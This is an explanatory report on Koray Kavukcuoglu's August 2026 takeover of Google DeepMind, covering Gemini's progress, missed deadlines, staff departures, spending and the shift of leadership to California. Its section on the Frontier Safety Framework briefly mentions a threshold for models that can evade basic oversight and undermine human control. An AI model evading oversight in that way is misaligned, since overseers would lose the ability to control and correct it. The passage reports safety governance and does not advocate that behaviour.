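Pichai created the post of chief AI architect on 11 June 2025. In his memo, he said its goals were "more seamless integration, faster iteration, and greater efficiency" in bringing models into Google's products. Kavukcuoglu, who was to move from London to California, had already been doing much of this work. In the preceding months, according to Semafor, he had helped product leaders find uses for the models and briefed people around the company on what future models would probably be able to do, so that they could design products for those abilities in advance.

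Google needed this because its models were improving faster than its products. Semafor pointed out that ChatGPT relied on a breakthrough by Google's researchers, which OpenAI had turned into a popular product first. Alphabet was also under pressure from investors to show returns on its AI-related investment, which it expected to reach $75 billion in 2025, Reuters reported.

Kavukcuoglu thought that putting a model into products helped researchers improve it as well, because they learn what it still lacks by watching people use it. "You don't want to build intelligence in a black box", he said at the 2026 conference. He also judged a new model by whether it would help him and his colleagues with their work the next day.

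Little was made public about the powers that came with the post. In *How Google's New AI Architect Plans to Spread Gemini Everywhere* (2025), a profile in The Information, nine current and former employees who had worked directly with him described him as a fixer who kept the Gemini project running and managed the large egos in the laboratory. When Brin wanted to get a team more AI chips, hire a researcher or move an employee to another department, he messaged Kavukcuoglu. His role in these decisions about scarce resources gave him much more influence than a technical adviser would have.

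The promotion of August 2026 gave Kavukcuoglu authority over the whole laboratory and ended his duty to report to Hassabis. His rank and his access to Google's chief executive stayed the same, because he had been a senior vice president under Pichai since June 2025. The wider authority probably mattered more than the end of the reporting line, since Hassabis had already handed over much of the work on Gemini, though Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, calls the end of that line "the real promotion".

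### The Gemini models of 2025 and 2026

Google introduced the first Gemini models in December 2023. The largest scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Google reported that this was better than human experts. The Information still counted the early models among the also-rans. Gemini's reputation improved in 2025 with Gemini 2.5, a series that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google presented the series' main advances as reasoning, working with long documents, handling images and sound as well as text, and performing agentic tasks. By June 2025, the Gemini family was widely regarded as the best in the industry, according to Semafor.

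Gemini 3 followed in November 2025. According to figures Google published at its release, the Pro model scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 21.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 26.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%, compared with 88.1% for GPT-5.1.

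Gemini 3 led on most tests but not all, although Nolan writes that it outperformed all its rivals. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, Gemini 3 Pro solved 76.2% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2%. The gap was tiny, but programming was the field where Google would soon have the most trouble.

Google also put the new model into its products quickly. In Search, Gemini 3 could build a small interactive program in response to a question, according to OODA Loop's summary of a newspaper interview with Kavukcuoglu. Pichai had created the architect's post to speed up this kind of integration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was worried enough to declare a "code red" and told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

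New models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon left Google trying to catch up again, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that his firm had ranked Google's model as the smartest in the world only "for a brief moment".

An engineer at the laboratory told Nolan that the later problems dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT as a chatbot while its rivals pulled ahead in coding and agents. Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect that same summer. The engineer did not blame him personally, and Hassabis, Pichai and Brin all had a say in the company's priorities. Still, anyone who credits Kavukcuoglu with Gemini 3 should also hold him partly responsible for the neglect of coding, since he was overseeing the models in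 both cases.

At the I/O conference in May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which focused mainly on coding. Vinyals said a new Flash often outperformed the larger Pro model of the previous generation. He attributed this to distillation, a method he had developed years earlier with Dean and Geoffrey Hinton. In distillation, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a smaller "student" model trains to reproduce those probabilities. The student learns more from them than from the correct answers alone, because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. In an early experiment, the three researchers distilled 50 image-recognition models into one, but Gemini needs only one very good teacher.

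Google presented Gemini Omni at the same conference. Earlier Gemini models could take in several kinds of material but mostly produced text, and Google had a separate model, Veo, for making videos. Kavukcuoglu said Omni came from training the two abilities, interpreting material and generating video, together. He hoped this would help it represent motion and physical events more accurately, so that it could simulate the results of a decision before making it. Google also announced the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro at the conference, but the model was still unfinished when he took over the laboratory.

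### How Hassabis handed over Gemini

*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said his departure had been at least a year in the making and that he had increasingly handed the running of the Gemini models and consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu. They also said nobody forced him out. He got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred science. Albergotti interviewed him in June 2026 and found him uninterested in talking about Google's AI products.

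People close to Hassabis have an obvious reason to present his exit as voluntary, but their account of the transfer itself is well supported. *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (2026), in The Information, went further and said that Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, had been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis's own August 2026 memo also suggested this.

It is less clear who started the process. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis, which makes it sound more like Google's decision than his own preference. Both accounts could be true, since Pichai may have been glad to take away duties that Hassabis no longer wanted. Another engineer reported never seeing Hassabis walking around the area where the Gemini team worked. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited the one in California.

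Much of this did not show in the official structure. Constantin writes that Hassabis demanded and won more control in 2024, after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator. The Gemini app team came under him that year. *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025) puts the laboratory's staff at 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Hassabis was formally in charge of more people than ever while leaving more and more of the work on Gemini to his deputy.

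Brin described the new arrangement in June 2026, at an event for AI researchers and industry leaders. Asked how he shared responsibilities with Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis, he said that he was deeply involved in Gemini and worked closely with Kavukcuoglu, according to The Straits Times. "I poke and prod him and the team", he said, and admitted that this was sometimes "a little bit disruptive". He added, "But Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff."

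The question was partly about Hassabis, but the published quotations don't mention him. The quotations fit the profile from a year earlier, in which Brin sent requests and Kavukcuoglu found the people and chips. Officially Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai and Hassabis, but much of the daily pressure came from Brin.

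## What he took over in August 2026

Brin's prodding became more urgent in the spring of 2026. That April, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, he spoke to hundreds of employees at a town hall and urged Google DeepMind to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Cai. He had rallied staff similarly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. This time he also used his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about Brin's recent involvement.

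When Kavukcuoglu took charge four months later, the laboratory was still behind in the kind of AI that businesses most wanted to buy, and it was losing senior researchers. But nearly a billion people used its app, and it belonged to a very profitable company that was rapidly building data centers.

### The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

In May Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month. It missed that target and then another in mid-July. By 10 August Nolan counted three missed deadlines, though she gives no date for the third. Two people familiar with the matter told Cai that Google had delayed the model by two months after internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding.

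Meanwhile, on 21 July, Google released three smaller models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, the even cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security flaws in software. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call* the next day, Pichai (2026) told investors that 3.5 Pro was "currently in testing" and that the main training of Gemini 4 had begun. Almost three weeks later, a spokesperson also told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was in testing. Neither is reported to have given a new date for it.

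By the time Kavukcuoglu took over, Google was already training a more ambitious successor to 3.5 Pro, so each further month of delay shortened the time in which 3.5 Pro could be Google's best model.

Four of Cai's sources blamed old structural problems, saying that Google's bureaucracy made it slower than its rivals to release models. Two added that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding. Google declined to comment. The claims fit what the engineers told Nolan about the company's priorities in the summer of 2025, since a shortage of chips does the most damage to low-priority work.

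### Why coding mattered

By the summer of 2026, Google's rivals were selling products based on their coding agents to people who weren't programmers. Anthropic had built Cowork on the technology behind Claude Code, its programming tool, so that office workers could hand over multi-step tasks such as organizing files or drafting documents. OpenAI planned something similar with its programming tool, Codex, and an all-purpose "super app". An agent that can change files, run programs and check the results has most of the skills it needs for office work, so a laboratory with weak coding agents was also at a disadvantage in this larger market.

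One of the engineers told Nolan that the company had "dropped the ball a little bit" on coding. The engineer added that by the time anyone noticed such a mistake, months had passed and the effort to catch up had become political. A second engineer said coding was now a major focus. Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

Coding ability also affects how quickly a company can build its own products. Pichai told investors that a Chrome team expected to finish a two-year job in three months using Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents. That was a forecast about a single project, but if such gains are common, a lab with weaker coding models will also be slower to improve them. This is probably part of why Brin cared about both coding and recursive self-improvement.

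Google's product in this market, Antigravity, had more than 2.4 million weekly users in July, and more than 9 million developers a month were building with the company's models. But Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that those models were significantly behind on tests of coding agents.

Google's strongest released model on his firm's general index of intelligence was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. That put Google sixth or seventh among developers. The ranking somewhat understates Google's strength, because Flash is its smaller line and the missing Pro model would presumably have scored higher. But the internal tests suggest that even the Pro model would not have caught up in coding.

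Google was doing better in some other fields. According to Cai, executives said Google was at the frontier in video generation. Pichai claimed that the new cybersecurity model, paired with an agent called CodeMender, performed as well as much larger models.

Some outsiders thought Hassabis's own interests had contributed to the problem. Dan Shipper, the head of the AI subscription company Every, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that Hassabis considered other research more important for his long-term goal, even if it mattered less for current competition. Shipper's example was world models, which learn to simulate how an environment changes. By this argument, the change of leader would make it easier to put coding first. But Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing Gemini for more than a year, so Hassabis's preferences can explain only part of the neglect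 of coding.

### The departures

The most prominent researchers to leave that summer went in two groups:

| News of the departure | Researcher | Work at Google | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Co-lead of Gemini | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | John Jumper | Co-inventor of AlphaFold | Anthropic |
| 5 August 2026 | Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google; co-lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop |
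| 5 August 2026 | Oriol Vinyals | Co-lead of Gemini | Discovery Loop |
| 5 August 2026 | Quoc Le | Co-founder of Google Brain | Discovery Loop |
| 5 August 2026 | Sanjay Ghemawat | Google Senior Fellow | Discovery Loop |

On 22 June, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Shazeer and Jumper had announced their moves within the same week. Jumper had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also left for Anthropic.

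Shazeer's exit reduced Gemini's four co-leads to three, and the exits of Dean and Vinyals left only Kavukcuoglu.

#### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a business committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is a founding investor, with a stake of undisclosed size, and will supply its cloud computing. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the founders could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. The Next Web, citing an interview the four founders gave to Wired, reported that they had come up with the idea only weeks earlier and had no staff or office yet.

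A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's change of role were unconnected. People close to Hassabis said his move had been at least a year in the making, which partly supports this but doesn't explain why Google announced both on the same afternoon.

Its stake and the cloud contract may help Alphabet recover some of what it lost, but Kavukcuoglu's laboratory gets none of the founders' time and, as far as anyone has reported, has no right to their results. He also took over the staff they left behind. Three sources told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately explain what would happen to those teams or their projects.

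#### Why people were leaving

Money was one reason. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the rival laboratories offered salaries like those of professional athletes, along with shares that could make early employees billionaires. Employees told her that some colleagues were hurrying to join companies before they went public, because their shares might then rise sharply. Google could not easily match this because its parent company had been public for more than 20 years. It paid some staff large bonuses to stay.

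Bonuses did little to relieve exhaustion. An engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said constant crunch time "usually doesn't work that well". The criticism was awkward for Kavukcuoglu, who had just asked staff to work faster. Google responded that the field was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work.

Other employees objected to how Google let customers use its models. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at the laboratory, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider because they feared Gemini would be used in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and said the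 deal had triggered his decision. He had tried to win Dean's support.

In May, employees in London began campaigning for a union, the first formal attempt at a leading AI laboratory. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides were already arguing about which employees the union would represent.

The accounts of low morale come from three current employees and one former one, out of a staff of more than 5,000, so they don't show how common burnout was. The departures are firmer evidence. They include three of the four people who had been directing Gemini and some of the most experienced scientists outside it.

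### Money, chips and users

In his memo of 5 August, Pichai nevertheless argued that Google was well placed to compete because it had "amazing talent" and "world-class compute", and because its products brought AI to more people than any other company's. The claim about talent was the hardest to defend, since Dean and three well-known colleagues left that day. There was much better evidence for the claims about compute and reach.

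Two weeks earlier, Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from between $180 billion and $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*. Capital spending pays for lasting assets, here mainly data centers, chips and networks. The middle of the new range is about $550 million a day. Alphabet's capital spending in the second quarter was $44.9 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier (S&P Global, 2026).

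The spending plan covered all of Alphabet rather than Kavukcuoglu's laboratory alone, and none of the reports gives the laboratory's share. The new equipment also had to serve Search and Google Cloud's customers, who had signed up for $514 billion of future business. Pichai told investors that the company was still "supply constrained". Google DeepMind and Google Cloud had disagreed over how to allocate tensor processing units, the AI chips that Google designs itself, and a source told Cai that cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu to ease the tension. If he does so by giving the cloud division more chips, researchers will have fewer for training and experiments.

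The spending was also using up Alphabet's cash. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that the company's cash flow had turned negative for the first time. S&P Global reports that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell 74.1%. A 74.1% fall from a positive figure would still leave it positive, so the two reports can't both be right if they describe the same measure. Either way, Alphabet had much less cash to spare than a year earlier, and investors had more reason to want results from its AI.

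Alphabet's businesses could support much of this. Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue rose 82% from a year earlier to $24.8 billion, and its operating profit was $8.8 billion. Alphabet also had a paper gain on its stake of roughly 14% in Anthropic, a competitor whose valuation had tripled during the quarter. That gain accounted for around $80 billion of Alphabet's $112.1 billion net income, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*. Anthropic was thus one of Alphabet's best investments, but it had also hired Jumper and overtaken Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu's job was to beat it.

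The best evidence of Google's strength was its number of users. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July, up from 750 million in February, and its daily users had tripled in a year. AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, had more than a billion monthly users. Developers and businesses were also using the models more. The systems that give them access processed about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of text, per minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

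The app gained 200 million monthly users while Google's models were falling behind. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a summary probably do not notice the difference between the best model and the sixth best, and Google can offer them its own through products they already use. Programmers and companies buying agents are more likely to compare models. The app's growth therefore shows that Google could attract users with a model that was merely good, but not that it could do without a better one for coding.

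Hill-Smith thought Google might do very well in AI overall even without the leading model, because it owned the chips, the cloud and the applications. He said winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu therefore had more time than the head of a start-up would. But Pichai had put him in charge of the laboratory to reach the frontier, so strong sales elsewhere at Alphabet would not count as success for him.

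### The Frontier Safety Framework

Kavukcuoglu also took over Google DeepMind's published rules for dealing with severe risks from its models, the Frontier Safety Framework. The laboratory introduced the framework in May 2024. The version in force in August 2026 was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

The rules in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) depend on "critical capability levels". A model reaches one of these levels when its abilities could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds protections. For each level, the company recommends how well to guard the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) against theft. It bases its security levels on a scale from the research organization RAND, on which higher numbers mean stronger protection.

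| Area | What a model at the critical level can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result | 2+ |
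| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. One concerns models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A model reaches it when the company can no longer rule out that the model could, without further protections, significantly undermine human control.

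#### How a release works

Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each level. If it reaches the level for cyberattacks, for example, developers add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and watching for suspicious accounts, and testers try to get around them. Staff then assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. The company can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

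The company may consider what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a release by Google adds little danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but it makes the test easier for a laboratory that is behind, because others will often have released the same abilities first. If Kavukcuoglu catches up, he can rely on this argument less often.

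The two levels for AI research are the most relevant to Brin's plans, because a model good enough for recursive self-improvement would probably reach them. At these levels, the company requires safeguards for public releases and for risky uses inside Google, but not for further development of the model.

#### Who decides

Google does not name who makes the decision under the framework. The governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research group, welcomes the lower thresholds and stricter security but criticizes this section as thin. The section does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also points out that the text now refers to "Google" where earlier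 versions had "Google DeepMind", which makes it even less clear whether the laboratory decides alone.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on long-term risks but does not approve individual models. The forum is very likely the framework's "governance function", though neither document makes the connection. Google does not list the forum's members or chair.

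No source shows that Kavukcuoglu took over responsibility for the framework, or for releases under it, in August 2026. Pichai's memo does not list it among his duties. No source shows that Hassabis had this responsibility before, either, so his withdrawal from daily management does not establish who has it now.

The closest thing to evidence that Kavukcuoglu has authority over model releases is the spokesperson's statement to Cai that he has the final say on major decisions for the laboratory. Releasing a flagship model is probably one of those decisions, but the published remark does not mention safety reviews or the Launch Review forum. If he does have that authority, the executive under the most pressure to release Gemini models quickly can also overrule colleagues who want to hold one back.

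## Did AI power at Google move from London to California?

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind from London, while Kavukcuoglu runs it from Mountain View. Soon after the announcement, Constantin argued in The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* that this change of location was the real story. In Constantin's view, Google was pulling its AI leadership out of London, and the strategy Hassabis had centralized there was now run from California.

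For the geography, Constantin links to a Bloomberg news report, which The Straits Times published on 6 August 2026, and cites nobody else. The two articles therefore amount to one piece of reporting, though they differ in what they claim:

| Subject | Bloomberg in The Straits Times | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| AI leadership | Google is concentrating it in Mountain View | Google is also "pulling" it out of London |
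| Kavukcuoglu's move | In 2026 | "In the past year" |
| Other moves and exits | One more leader moved to California; two London veterans left or plan to leave | Does not mention these three |
| London's future | Google calls it an important hub, and Hassabis stays | Not mentioned |
| Kavukcuoglu as Pichai's successor | Not mentioned | "Some now tip him", without saying who |
| A falling-out with Hassabis | Not mentioned | Suspected, according to a Bloomberg columnist |

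Bloomberg's headline also describes a shift of "AI power" to California, so The Next Web did not invent the idea. But Bloomberg included Google's reply, which Constantin left out.

There is very little evidence for the talk that Kavukcuoglu will succeed Pichai. The Next Web names nobody who expects it, though The Information also raised the subject in a headline in the week of the announcement. Journalists had earlier wondered the same about Hassabis. The full headline of Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI* ends with "and maybe its future". Anyone who runs the laboratory probably attracts such speculation.

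### Who moved, and when

When Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect in June 2025, Kavukcuoglu was due to move from London to California. Bloomberg dates the move to 2026, and The Next Web says he moved "in the past year", which could mean any time after the summer of 2025. He seems most likely to have agreed to the move in mid-2025 and settled in Mountain View between January and July 2026, though no source gives the month.

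The date matters because The Next Web treats two events as one. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had taken over the development of Gemini's models more than a year before August 2026. If so, he was probably still based in London when he took over, and he kept the job when he moved to California some months later. The announcement of 5 August put him in charge of the rest of the laboratory, but it didn't change where Gemini was led from.

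Bloomberg presents the concentration of leaders in Mountain View as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear how far that explains Kavukcuoglu's move, because Google was already planning it in June 2025 and accounts of Gemini's standing at that time differ. Semafor reported that month that Gemini was widely seen as the best in the industry, while Cai writes that Google caught up with its rivals only in November. The wish to catch up better explains the move of Sebastian Borgeaud, who also went from Britain to California. He had helped lead the work on text for the first Gemini models, and Bloomberg describes him as the head of a key coding effort. Coding was the laboratory's most urgent problem, so his move suggests that Google wanted the people responsible for fixing it in California.

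Other senior people left the London office altogether. David Silver, who helped create DQN, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Simon Bouton, the laboratory's chief experience officer, who oversaw operational staff, left after 13 years. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he was planning to join CuspAI, another London company. Nolan adds that John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, the AlphaFold veterans who went to Anthropic, had also been based in London.

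These exits weakened London but did not strengthen Mountain View. Google's California side was losing people too, including Dean and Le, who had co-founded Google Brain there. The departures are good evidence that Google had trouble keeping senior researchers, but they provide little evidence about whether power moved between its offices.

Bloomberg's sources complained that Google Brain and DeepMind researchers kept working on separate continents after the 2023 merger, and that this complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places. This is plausible, since 9 a.m. in Mountain View is 5 p.m. in London. Hassabis described a different problem, from before the merger, in remarks that Fortune (2026) published in February. He recalled that it was "getting complicated having two groups", especially because of the computing power they needed. The merger had already addressed that problem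 by combining the two organizations.

Distance also didn't prevent Google's best recent result, Gemini 3. If Bloomberg's date for Kavukcuoglu's move is right, Google released Gemini 3 before he moved, in November 2025, and missed its deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro in the year he settled in Mountain View. This timing makes the two-site arrangement a doubtful explanation for why Gemini fell behind. It doesn't show that the move did any harm, since the neglect of coding went back to 2025 and a reorganization takes time to produce results.

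### What remains in London

Hassabis is staying in London, where Google recently unveiled a new office. The company told Bloomberg that the city was still an important hub for its AI talent and ambitions. Speaking to Nolan, a spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View and said that much of Google DeepMind's leadership would remain in London with Hassabis.

Google had good reasons to say this, because its London staff were anxious and a union campaign was under way there. The statements may all be true, but "hub" is vague, and a leader can be based in London without deciding anything important about Gemini. But employees told Nolan that they had heard rumors of a shift to California for months and felt a "background pressure" of things moving there.

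Staff numbers by site would help settle where the research happens, but the published totals, such as the figure of more than 6,000 in Briefly, don't separate the offices. Thousands of researchers could stay where they are after two well-known people move to California, or whole teams could slowly follow them.

Hassabis told Fortune (2026) in April that he had started DeepMind in London because it had "incredible talent" that American companies were overlooking, and he expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. He also objected to having AI made only by people "from 20 square miles of the U.S." A manager concerned mainly with the release date of the next Gemini model would instead see London's distance from California as a drawback.

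Kavukcuoglu makes the final decisions for the laboratory, and both he and Pichai work in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu already had much of his influence over Gemini before the August announcement. Four of Cai's sources said that in the months after he became chief AI architect, he became the central figure in shaping the models, while some leaders at Google DeepMind lost influence. One of these sources said Brin backed him.

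The leadership of Gemini moved to California, mostly before August 2026, and the daily management of the whole laboratory followed on 5 August. London had never held all of the power over AI at Google. Headquarters had controlled DeepMind's money since 2014, and one of the two groups that merged in 2023 was Californian from the start. Bloomberg's narrower claim, that Google was gathering the leaders of Gemini in one place, is well supported. The Next Web's broader claim is right about management but unproven for research.

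The Information's Martin Peers went to the other extreme, writing that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory. That is fair about Gemini, but Peers overlooks how the change affected the laboratory's position inside Google.

### Why Hassabis stepped back

By his own account, Hassabis chose to go. In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), he described a "pivotal moment in human history" in which people had to get the next steps towards AGI right. Albergotti, who has interviewed him several times, writes that his passions are solving scientific puzzles with AI and making sure it doesn't accidentally cause a catastrophe. Two of Cai's sources date his withdrawal much earlier than other accounts do, saying he handed the management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting it started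 in 2023.

Google supports this account. A spokesperson denied that the change was related to Gemini's results and said Hassabis had long been considering it, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarized a Guardian report.

The Next Web gives a less friendly account, which begins in early 2024, when Gemini's output drew public ridicule. At a meeting that March, Hassabis told his staff that they were responsible for building the technology and others at Google for getting it to users, The Information reported. The same article said control was what he most wanted and did not have. According to The Next Web, he then demanded more control, got it, and consolidated his power in London, thousands of miles from Google's headquarters.

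Constantin relies on Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, for what happened next. Olson wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top, in which Kavukcuoglu had outmaneuvered Hassabis. Google has not responded to this.

The first half of the story is well supported. The Information described the problem at the time, and Google put the Gemini app team under Hassabis later that year. The second half is much weaker. The Next Web says Olson's sources only suspect a falling-out, and it calls the idea "informed speculation". Olson has covered DeepMind's relations with Google for years, so her sources may well be good, but there is no account of a particular quarrel or of a decision that Hassabis lost.

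Other reporting shows Kavukcuoglu gaining influence. A source told Axios that he had successfully navigated the company's complex internal politics and had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. He could have gained that influence without driving out his boss, since Hassabis may have been handing over the work voluntarily.

The dates suggest that Hassabis's exit was voluntary. He began to hand over Gemini no later than the summer of 2025, and perhaps in 2023. Google fell behind again only after Gemini 3, so that setback can't have started the handover, though it may have hastened the end of it. One of the laboratory's engineers told Nolan that when something at Google is clearly failing, the company usually responds with "a huge reorg", with new priorities and a new division of computing power.

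The claim that Hassabis stepped back voluntarily is weak mainly because it comes mostly from Hassabis himself, Google, and people who know how he thinks. It also doesn't explain why Google didn't make Kavukcuoglu chief executive, as it could have done if Hassabis only wanted more time for science. Most likely, Hassabis did want to leave daily management, and Pichai used the opportunity to tie the laboratory more closely to Google. This is an inference from the outcome, since neither man has said so.

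### DeepMind's autonomy since 2014

Hassabis had expected a very different arrangement when he sold the company. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the early years, DeepMind would operate separately and keep control while using Google's cash and computing power. The founders also got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes.

DeepMind could not have funded itself as an independent company. It had few outside customers and lost £282 million in 2017, though that was a small sum for Google. Google absorbed DeepMind's health team soon afterwards, which angered some of the team's members.

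Meanwhile the founders were seeking legal autonomy through a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The talks lasted for years and ended in 2021 without an agreement, as Olson reported at the time for The Wall Street Journal. People who know Hassabis have traced his wish for independence to a belief that he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely.

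The merger with Google Brain two years later made Hassabis's laboratory responsible for Google's most important AI models, so he could no longer expect the company to leave it alone. Cai describes a gradual erosion of DeepMind's autonomy since 2014, driven by Google's wish to put its AI into more software and earn more from it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

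On 6 August 2026, staff heard that several nontechnical teams were moving into Google's corporate structure. The transfer is the most concrete step in this direction since the merger. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about it, and nobody has said which teams were moving. Bouton, who oversaw operational staff, was planning to leave at about the same time. The two events may be connected, but no one has reported a link.

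The effect depends on what those teams do. A laboratory with its own recruiters, lawyers and press officers can hire, negotiate and speak publicly on its own terms. If teams like these now report to Google, Kavukcuoglu will need managers outside his laboratory to cooperate on things Hassabis could order directly. If the teams mostly look after buildings and travel, very little will change for the researchers.

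One engineer told Nolan that the loss of a separate chief executive was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". According to InternetUA, a former Google executive made a similar point to The Guardian and added that commercial work increasingly dominated the company's AI laboratories. Google's promise of research autonomy may be sincere, but it covers much less than the founders had asked for, since Google can let researchers choose their methods and still decide the laboratory's purpose.

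### Safety decisions without a separate chief executive

As of August 2026, no safety decision was known to have come out differently because of the change, so its effect can only be inferred. The most plausible risk is that Kavukcuoglu both runs the laboratory that tests Gemini and is responsible for getting Gemini into Google's products. Before August, a researcher who thought a product deadline was forcing a model out too early could in principle appeal to Hassabis, who was not responsible for that deadline in the same way. That appeal would now go to Kavukcuoglu and then to Pichai. Nolan writes that the reorganization seems to remove a layer between the laboratory and a parent company focused on turning research into commercial and government business.

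Kavukcuoglu may also find it harder to refuse a request from Pichai than Hassabis would have. Hassabis, a founder with a Nobel Prize, could have refused at less risk to his career than most executives, whereas Kavukcuoglu owes his new post to Pichai. Many people saw Hassabis as a good steward of increasingly powerful AI, according to Axios. Nothing suggests that Kavukcuoglu cares less about safety, and in 2023 he argued publicly for better testing of advanced models.

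A strong counterargument is that the old arrangement had not been much of a check. In February 2025, while Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and he co-wrote the post explaining the decision. He still held the title in April 2026, when Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. And if he had been handing over Gemini since 2023, he was probably not examining each release very closely by the end. On this evidence, losing a separate chief executive removes a protection that Google DeepMind might have needed in a future dispute, but Hassabis had rarely, if ever, used it in public.

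Hassabis may even have more influence on the largest questions now. At the meeting on 6 August, he spoke about how AI could advance science and change society, the subjects he is supposed to concentrate on as chair. He has time for them, and his post at Alphabet lets him raise them with Pichai. But he no longer controls the models, so he will have to persuade the people who do.

The London staff trying to form a union have a different kind of influence. The Pentagon agreement prompted their campaign, and many of them were already angry that Google had dropped its weapons pledge. Nolan reports that they now worry American managers will be less willing to compromise in the negotiations. If they win recognition, the union could limit how Google uses Gemini, and the union's strength would depend partly on how much of the work stays in London.

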